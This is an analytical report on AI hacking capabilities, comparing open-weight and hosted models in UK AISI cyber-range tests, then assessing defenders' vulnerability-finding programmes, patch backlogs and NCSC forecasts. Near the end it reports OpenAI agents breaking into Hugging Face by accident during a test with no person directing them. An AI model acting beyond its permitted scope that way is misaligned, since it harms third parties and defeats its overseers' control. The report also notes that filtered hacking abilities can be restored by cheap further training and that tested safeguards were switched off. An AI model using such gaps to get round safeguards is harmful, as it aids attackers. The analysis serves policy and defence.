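Restrictions on a hosted model therefore delay wide access to its abilities more than they prevent it. Defenders get this warning time with each generation of models. If open-weight models always trail by five months, attackers who can't get past the safeguards on hosted models are using AI as capable as the hosted models of five months earlier. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

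### How AISI measures the gap

AISI finds the hosted model closest to an open-weight model in hacking ability, then counts the months between their release dates. For its July 2026 estimate, it used its cyber ranges and 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest hosted model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
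| GLM-5.2 | Ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones suggests a longer gap, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and wasn't the best hosted model at hacking even at release. AISI gives results on cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls on one lacks hacking skill or is just bad at sticking to a long plan.

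Other measurements roughly agree. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. According to 4o4-ai, a study of time horizons on hacking tasks found that the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

An average can hide large differences between skills. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it failed in all 41 attempts to produce the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Nobody could yet say how long the warning time would be for that skill.

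How far open-weight models trail in ability depends on the pace of progress as well as the gap in months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind the leader can complete tasks 36 to 55% as long as the leader can. If progress speeds up and the gap in months stays the same, open-weight models fall further behind in ability, but the models attackers can download also improve faster.

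### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July, AISI couldn't tell whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but by November one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's new model with Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 solved; average of 20 steps out of 23 | 2 of 10 solved; average of 19 steps |
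| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 solved | None solved; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 solved | None of 12 solved |

Doing Life is a small corporate network with basic protections, and the model starts inside it. In the advanced version, the model starts outside without login credentials and has to get in through a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. Kimi's one success in the advanced version is some evidence about its ability to break into a network, which the Zero Energy results couldn't provide.

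Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but their similar average number of steps suggests they are close in capability. Neither model solved Zero Energy, which OpenAI's Astra models had solved, so open-weight models had not caught up with the best hosted models of late 2026.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot supplies it. Kimi refused nothing. An attacker can therefore use Kimi as AISI tested it, but would have to defeat Anthropic's safeguards to use Mythos 5 the same way. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that, as in earlier tests, no human defenders watched the networks, and that AISI cautioned that the results don't necessarily show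 that either model could break into a well-defended network.

### Counting the months

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The warning time was therefore about five months.

Other start and end dates are defensible. November is the better end date because Moonshot could still have monitored users or withdrawn Kimi K3.1 Pro until the weights were out. Counting only to 23 October, when the model became available on Moonshot's own servers, gives about four and a half months. The start date matters more. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, so much of the ability had existed since April. Counting from April gives about seven months of warning, although only the organisations Anthropic had selected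 could use Mythos Preview to prepare.

AISI published its comparison on 8 December, a month after the weights were released, so a defender relying on it would have learned only then that the warning time was over.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough estimate from a handful of models, but according to Martin, the NCSC also thinks open-weight models will likely match today's best hosted models in 2027.

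### What the gap leaves out

AISI gives each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At the prices AISI used in July, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. For a criminal who wants to attack thousands of badly defended companies, a cheap model that is good enough may be more useful than the best one, so the warning time may end before the open-weight model matches the best model's ability.

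Those are the developers' advertised prices, and running a very large model privately is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers stored in its weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Attackers who want privacy need either expensive hardware of their own or a hosting company that won't monitor what they do. Hosting companies could therefore do some of the monitoring that the developer no longer can, but an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't monitor its customers.

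Counting from release dates also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI was already discussing Astra's possible Critical rating in August, before the model came out. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the strongest existing models than the published gap suggests. This extra lag gives defenders more time only if somebody uses the unreleased models on their behalf. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models in its tests because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them, which would make the measured gap too large.

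### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by changing its training. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although it had not set out to teach the model to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where the model learns from rewards. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding material.

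Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has three attempts to write a working exploit for each of a set of recently disclosed flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Part of that drop may be chance. All four scores match a 21-task test with 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks solved. If the test is that small, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks after the removal, and two versions of equal ability could easily differ by that much.

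This filtering was also late and partial. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering from the start of training has worked better in biology. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) were trained without text on certain dangerous biology topics. They kept their general abilities and stayed weak on those topics through 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge.

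Filtering training data from the start can fail too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld viral proteins from the training data of small protein models. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, but further training restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it would probably be much higher for a model as large as Kimi. Still, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing weights. That justification looks weak for models of this kind, since the filtered ability can be restored for about $80.

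Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of training data than virology. A model can write excellent code without training on virology, but exploiting a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as fixing one. A developer who removed all of that knowledge would have a much worse coding model.

### The argument over open release

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders. A hospital can use one to examine its systems without sending confidential data to another company. It can also adapt the model to its own equipment, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to a model's weights.

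Defenders outside the United States have a further reason to want open-weight models. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. No government can do that with a model people have already downloaded. Moonshot adds that open access helps people audit old software that rarely gets a security review, and that it is better for capabilities to spread gradually.

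The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. A developer can relax its rules for a hosted model the following week if they turn out to be too strict, but it can't recall published weights if the model turns out to be too dangerous. Publication also gives everyone the model at once, so the developer can't vet users to give a hospital access while refusing people who want to extort money from that hospital.

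The harm a model release adds depends on what attackers can already use. Moonshot says it doesn't want open-weight models to push the limits of AI hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. A rule of staying behind hosted models preserves some warning time, but it sets no upper limit, because the level Moonshot may publish rises whenever hosted models improve. It also treats abilities restricted by safeguards as though attackers already had them. If the safeguards on hosted models work, publishing a slightly weaker model without them can add a lot of risk.

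However, a developer that limits its models' hacking ability may not reduce the risk much if others don't do the same. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who wanted the skills Moonshot had removed could use DeepSeek's model instead. A limit on the hacking ability of published models would work only if all the leading open-weight developers followed it, and they operate under different governments.

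A more modest proposal is to offer a model on the developer's servers first and publish the weights only after outside tests. Moonshot left less than two weeks between the two steps, while AISI's results came out more than six weeks after the hosted release. Had it waited two months, Moonshot could have seen the results before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Maier suggests that other developers publish the same comparison of a model with and without the removed data. That would take little effort, but it wouldn't by itself keep a dangerous model off the internet. AISI thinks that measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

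### What could lengthen or shorten the gap

Computing power is one constraint on open-weight developers. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by putting substantially more computing power into the later training of K3, so a shortage of advanced chips would probably have slowed the company down. US export controls are meant to create such a shortage in China, but Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the controls did not fully work. Even fully effective controls would only delay future models and would not affect those already published.

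Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 matched leading models on ordinary benchmarks but was much weaker at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If so, the safeguards on hosted models also limit the hacking skills of open-weight models trained on their outputs.

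That benefit didn't last long in Moonshot's case. Its score on exploits rose from 33.3% with K3 to 81% with K3.1 Pro within a few months, and the company attributes the gain to broad training on code. A developer that can train a model to program well may not need anyone else's hacking examples.

The gap could also close suddenly if someone stole the weights of a hosted model. The thieves would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, and neither would anyone else if the thieves published the weights. Criminals have already tried to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, according to Anthropic's September report.

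The measured gap can change even if open-weight developers keep the same pace. If OpenAI or Anthropic holds back a finished model for three months to strengthen its safeguards, the gap looks three months shorter because it is counted from public release. Attackers don't get the ability any sooner, but defenders who depend on the public release have three months less to use it before attackers do.

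## Results from defenders who use the same models

The months before open-weight models catch up make people safer only if defenders use that time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give defenders access to their strongest models, and both publish counts of the results. So far, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them.

### Project Glasswing

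Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

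Outsiders can check very little of this. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch flaws in their own software, and these flaws appear in no public count. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before people install the patches, which is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret. But publishing the total number of fixes across all partners would not help attackers.

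More is public about Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The May figures below come from Anthropic's post and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
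| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers each week received roughly 150 reports and released 23 patches. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

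That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, some reports are mistaken, and many are recent. The totals are also not quite comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November figures (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

### What maintainers and outside reviewers found

Anthropic pays six security firms to check some of the findings before it reports them. Maintainers then judge the findings themselves. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has also reviewed the public records. The table uses figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and an earlier review by its researcher Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue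 of known vulnerabilities.

| Measure | Anthropic, its model or its reviewers | Maintainers or outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings that are real | 94.2% of the 6,376 that the firms reviewed | 6 of the 25 reports that curl's maintainers had judged |
| Findings of high or critical severity | 91.5%, according to Claude | 51.3% of the same findings, according to maintainers |
| CVE records | 230 | 442 |

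The 94.2% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers won't fix, for example because an attacker could hardly reach them. The curl reports don't directly contradict the firms' figure, because they came from a service Anthropic launched in October that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Curl's developers had also searched its code thoroughly beforehand. All six flaws they accepted were low severity.

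The gap in severity ratings matters more, because Anthropic emphasizes serious flaws in its headline numbers. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical. The firms agreed with that rating for 62.4% of those they checked. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious flaws. The maintainers' ratings suggest that even this estimate may be somewhat too high.

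VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and argues that the danger was exaggerated. Two cases are too few to tell, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%, a range that includes the 0.8% Rapid7 found for high-severity flaws in 2025. We would also expect a low rate if the programme worked, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers use them.

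VulnCheck's harshest criticism is that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. But over roughly the same period, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. Either the two pages count fixes differently or one is out of date. Cornelißen concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is sound and some rests on a misreading of the figures. Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is misleading, because most of those findings have not reached anyone who could fix them.

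### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 tested patches. Maintainers accepted 458 of the patches (69%), so 24% of the issues have led to an accepted fix. That is twice the share for Anthropic's reports, although the two companies count issues differently.

OpenAI's open-source programme covers about a tenth as many projects as Anthropic's reports do, but has produced seven accepted patches per project, compared with fewer than one for Anthropic's. OpenAI's method may explain part of the difference. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review findings before maintainers see them and help write the fixes, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

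Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanning tool, had examined 30,000 codebases by June, and that more than 500,000 findings had been automatically classified as fixed. The 500,000 figure is OpenAI's largest but least informative, because nobody has published how many of those findings were serious or even real.

GPT-6 Cyber's best-known result concerns the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of AI agents that looked for flaws, confirmed them, tested whether an attacker could use them and wrote patches. In one run it did all of this for 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the run cost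 $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. With the same software, GPT-5.6 Sol handled only 166 flaws, according to Bot Mutiny.

The Linux kernel figures are OpenAI's own, and a generated patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. The model's Firefox results are better supported, because Mozilla judged the severity of the flaws. OpenAI says the model found 81 new flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

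In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about and were preparing to exploit. This is one of the few public cases in which AI may have prevented a specific attack, although the account is Google's. By October 2025 Google's repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, all after human review. Both results predate the much stronger models of 2026.

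### From a finding to a safe machine

Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Users then have to install it.

| Step | Evidence of delay |
| --- | --- |
| Confirm | Outside firms had reviewed 17% of Anthropic's open-source findings by November |
| Report | 13% of the findings had reached maintainers |
| Write, test and release a fix | 12% of the reported flaws had a patch |
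| Install | The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix critical flaws fully |

Nearly 33,000 of Anthropic's findings had not reached a maintainer, and about 4,460 others had reached one but had not been patched. Many of the 33,000 will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, but a person has to determine which. Anthropic says human review limits its pace, and it has many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. More findings are therefore waiting for review than for a patch, although public criticism has focused on the missing patches.

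Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that already had a patch, and 75 of 530 did at the time. If maintainers fix ten flaws in two weeks and leave 90 open for a year, the average for the patched flaws is still two weeks.

Companies that own their code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic says this is because a company can change its own software directly, while an open-source fix usually has to go through an outside report and a volunteer. The customers used a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so the model's skill at writing patches can't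 be the main cause of the open-source delay.

A patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. People who find flaws often withhold the details for about 45 days after a patch appears, but they can't hide the patch itself. AI makes the comparison faster and cheaper, so organisations have less time to install each patch before attackers can exploit the flaw. When software makers release several times as many patches, organisations that install them slowly give attackers several times as many chances to attack before the fix is in place.

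Some equipment will never get the fix, because a hospital scanner or factory controller may run for 20 years, long after its manufacturer stops issuing updates, and its owner may not be able to switch it off for maintenance. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers fixed it, but each device maker still has to add the new version to its products and get it to customers. Owners of equipment that can't be updated have to limit the damage instead, for example by disconnecting it from the internet or restricting which computers can reach it.

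### The load on volunteer maintainers

A false vulnerability report takes almost no effort to send, but a maintainer may need hours to disprove it. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty program after seven AI-generated submissions in one week contained no real vulnerability, according to Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own*. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

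Accurate reports also add to maintainers' workload. The Linux kernel's developers used to fix about 500 catalogued flaws per release. They fixed more than 1,000 in version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). These figures count fixes, and many of the flaws are old, so the kernel did not become three times less safe. But Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

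AI can reduce the load if it supplies a fix with the report. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, once gave an AI tool a very simple instruction and got back 60 problems with proposed fixes. About two-thirds of the fixes were correct, though they still needed cleaning up, and even the wrong ones pointed to a real problem. By November, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in one part of the kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

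Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads the project, also saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. This could mean that AI tools have found most of the flaws they can. But GPT-6 Cyber exploited nearly six times as many kernel flaws as its predecessor, so a stronger model may cause another surge.

Duplicate work adds to the burden. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 entries in Anthropic's ledger marked as duplicates of other Anthropic findings. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects that AI-assisted researchers examining the same code will cause many more disclosures that several parties must coordinate.

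Linux has paid developers and strong corporate support, so it is better placed to cope than a small library with one volunteer. Paying for model use doesn't give that volunteer more time. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders but only $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source maintainers, whose time is scarcest. Companies can also do some of the work themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, has dealt with 400 vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project.

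### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification could reduce the number of flaws that need patching. Ordinary testing tries a program on only some inputs, because even a 16-byte input has more than 10^38 possible values. A formal proof shows that a certain kind of failure cannot happen for any permitted input. A separate program checks the proof and accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

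In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs in some libraries and had to patch them before it could write the proofs. Anthropic's account of the project, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), describes a library for RISC-V computer chips. Claude proved that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

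The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't extend to larger inputs or to programs that use the library in other ways. A program without memory errors can also still be insecure. For example, it could show one patient's records to another if it doesn't check who is requesting them. People have to choose which properties to prove, and proving the wrong ones offers little protection.

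The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. Its developers proved that the code does everything its specification requires. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries clearly took far less effort per library, but they establish a much weaker result, the absence of certain errors.

A valid proof of memory safety, even a narrow one, still holds within its limits when attackers get a better model. A search that finds nothing lacks this advantage, since the model may simply have been too weak and a better one may find a flaw next month. The proof has to be redone when the code changes, but AI reduces the effort of this repetitive work.

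### Detection and response

Much less evidence exists on whether AI helps defenders catch intruders. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank might have caught the fraud anyway, and one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Microsoft's controlled trial of its email-sorting agent found a large gain, but on only one narrow task.

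AISI's range tests and RAND's trial both left out active defenders, so they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. To find out, researchers would need to compare four situations: AI used by neither side, by attackers only, by defenders only, and by both.

Small improvements in detection could make intruders much less likely to escape. With the 10% hourly chance of detection assumed earlier, an intruder who needs 15.4 hours escapes about 20% of the time. If AI doubled the hourly chance to 20%, the intruder would escape about 3% of the time. For an intruder who needs 5.3 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its best run, the chance of escape would fall from 57% to 31%. The fastest attackers, who are also the most likely to use AI, would still escape far more often than slower ones.

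A system that detects more intruders may also raise more false alarms. Suppose a company records 100,000 harmless events a day and its AI wrongly flags 1% of them. Its staff would have 1,000 false alarms to check each day, and a real intrusion may wait in the queue. Letting the AI respond by itself would be fast enough to stop an attacking agent, but a wrong decision could block access to a hospital's records or shut down a factory.

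### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The case that AI favours defenders rests on their early access to models, access to source code and permission to test. Early access has clearly helped Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws before attackers could download a comparable model. It has done less for open-source software, where 12% of the reported flaws had been patched by Anthropic's November count. In the same week, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Nobody has shown that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at finding new flaws, but the programme's seven-month lead was running out while most of the known flaws remained unpatched.

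Access to source code gives defenders an advantage only when attackers don't have the same code. That holds for a company's private software, but most modern programs include open-source components, which attackers can also have a model read. Permission to test is a more lasting advantage. Defenders can examine their own networks openly, repeat a test as often as they like and ask the staff how a system works, while an intruder has to avoid notice.

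The main reply is that defenders can't fix flaws as fast as models find them. An attacker may need only one of the 948 Linux flaws, at an average cost of about $1,280, while defenders have to fix them all. However, one accepted fix can protect every machine that installs it, while each attacker has to find or buy a way in.

Claude's search did not create the flaws in the backlog, so a flaw on Anthropic's private list is no more dangerous than it was before Claude found it, unless someone steals the list or finds the same flaw independently. Independent discovery is a serious risk. The 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed and the public discussion of a third of the Linux flaws suggest that different searchers often find the same flaws, so attackers with good models will probably find many of those now waiting for review. This overlap also makes each fix more valuable, because it removes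 a flaw that an attacker would likely have found.

The balance therefore varies between organisations. A browser maker that owns its code, pays its developers and updates users' machines automatically can fix the flaws AI finds and protect its users within weeks. If AI finds flaws in a hospital scanner that no longer receives updates, the hospital learns that the scanner is unsafe but cannot patch it, and attackers learn about the flaws too.

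## Official assessments and forecasts

In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI would create a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large proportion that don't. The hospital scanner that can't be patched is in the second group. Forecasters combine many measurements of what has already happened, such as test results and attack counts, into a judgement about what comes next. Some of those measurements are secret. How far to trust the judgement depends partly on how accurate earlier ones were, and the NCSC has published enough of them to check.

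### What the probability words mean

UK intelligence analysts express likelihood in seven fixed terms, which the government guide *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
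| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

On this scale, a "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not, though in ordinary speech the phrase could mean almost any chance above zero. Events rated "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten, so if one does happen, that doesn't prove the forecaster wrong.

News reports often present official estimates of probability as certainties. In a June 2026 speech, the NCSC judged that attackers would "likely" (a probability of 55 to 75%) use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Computer Weekly's summary of the speech used "will" instead.

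### Three assessments

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) looked two years ahead, and its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends to 2028, as do several judgements in the agency's annual review of 3 November 2026. The last column of the table draws on the June speech and on that review as reported by Constantin and ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

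| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | Almost certain to rise | Almost certain to rise | Scale of hostile operations highly likely to rise |
| Impact | Almost certain to grow | Almost certain to grow | AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 |
| Novices and criminals | Novices gain most in phishing, from a low base | Skilled criminals sell AI tools that help novices, from a low base | Criminals' operations highly likely to become more efficient |
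| States | Almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced attacks | In the near term, only the most capable can use AI's full potential | China, Russia and others highly likely to use AI routinely by 2028 |
| Well and badly protected organisations | No forecast of a divide; everyone will struggle to spot phishing | Divide almost certain | Attackers likely to exploit old technology at scale |

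In 2024, the NCSC also rated how much AI would help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack. It expected AI to help novices a lot with phishing but not at all with moving through a network, where even the most capable states would gain little. It said more advanced uses would require large amounts of good training data, such as a collection of working malware, which few attackers had.

By May 2025, the NCSC expected the most significant change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lagged or stayed the same.

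The 2026 judgements focus on infrastructure and states. According to Constantin, the NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thought it highly likely that China intends to do so.

### How the 2024 assessment turned out

The forecast about phishing was right. The NCSC's 2025 review described attackers who had used AI to fully automate campaigns of targeted phishing emails, according to Alston Privacy, a blog by the law firm Alston & Bird.

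The forecast that volume and impact would rise is much harder to check. The NCSC wrote in advance that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. Nationally significant incidents then rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, which was consistent with the forecast, but fell to 80 the following year, when AI models were far better at hacking. Most of that fall came after the two-year forecast period had ended, so it doesn't refute the forecast. However, it shows that this test is poor, because the number of incidents can rise or fall a lot for reasons other than AI.

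The 2025 rise was also smaller among the more serious incidents. "Nationally significant" covers the top three categories of severity, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Incidents in the second category, "highly significant", rose by 50% (Jarnecki, 2025, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*). The total for all three categories rose by 129%, so the less serious incidents must have grown fastest.

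The NCSC's 2024 assessment was partly right about advanced attacks. The NCSC thought they were unlikely before 2025, and the first large public case was the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers were state-sponsored, as the NCSC would have expected. But they used Claude Code, a commercial product, and didn't need a private collection of malware to train a model. They also had Claude Code move through victims' networks, a stage at which the NCSC had expected AI to give little help.

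The NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which it defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. It warned that such a breakthrough could change its conclusions about malware and zero-days. It is debatable whether the 2025 models met that definition, but they were capable enough to make the NCSC's forecast about lateral movement look too low.

### How the 2025 assessment is turning out

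One of the clearest successes was the NCSC's forecast that attackers would almost certainly exploit the AI that organisations connect to their own systems and data. In October 2026, the thieves who stole from Binance used one of its internal AI tools to reach two developers' systems.

The forecast of a divide also looks right so far. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview, while the median organisation in Verizon's data took longer to fix critical flaws than a year earlier. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has continued to shrink, as the NCSC expected, but nobody has shown how much of that is due to AI.

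The judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" is harder to score. It has held for real attackers, since there is no confirmed public case of a malicious group running an advanced attack from start to finish without people. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign still chose the targets and stepped in at key moments, as did most of the attackers Anthropic described in September 2026. But the judgement would have failed as a forecast of what the technology could do. By December, OpenAI's Astra models could cross AISI's hardest simulated network without help, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by accident during a test, with no person directing them to.

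The NCSC's view that only the most capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term looks weaker after a lone activist used AI in 2026 to get into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations. Whether this case contradicts the NCSC's view is debatable, because "near term" has no date and nobody can say what AI's "full potential" is. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which is sensible but would fit almost any outcome.

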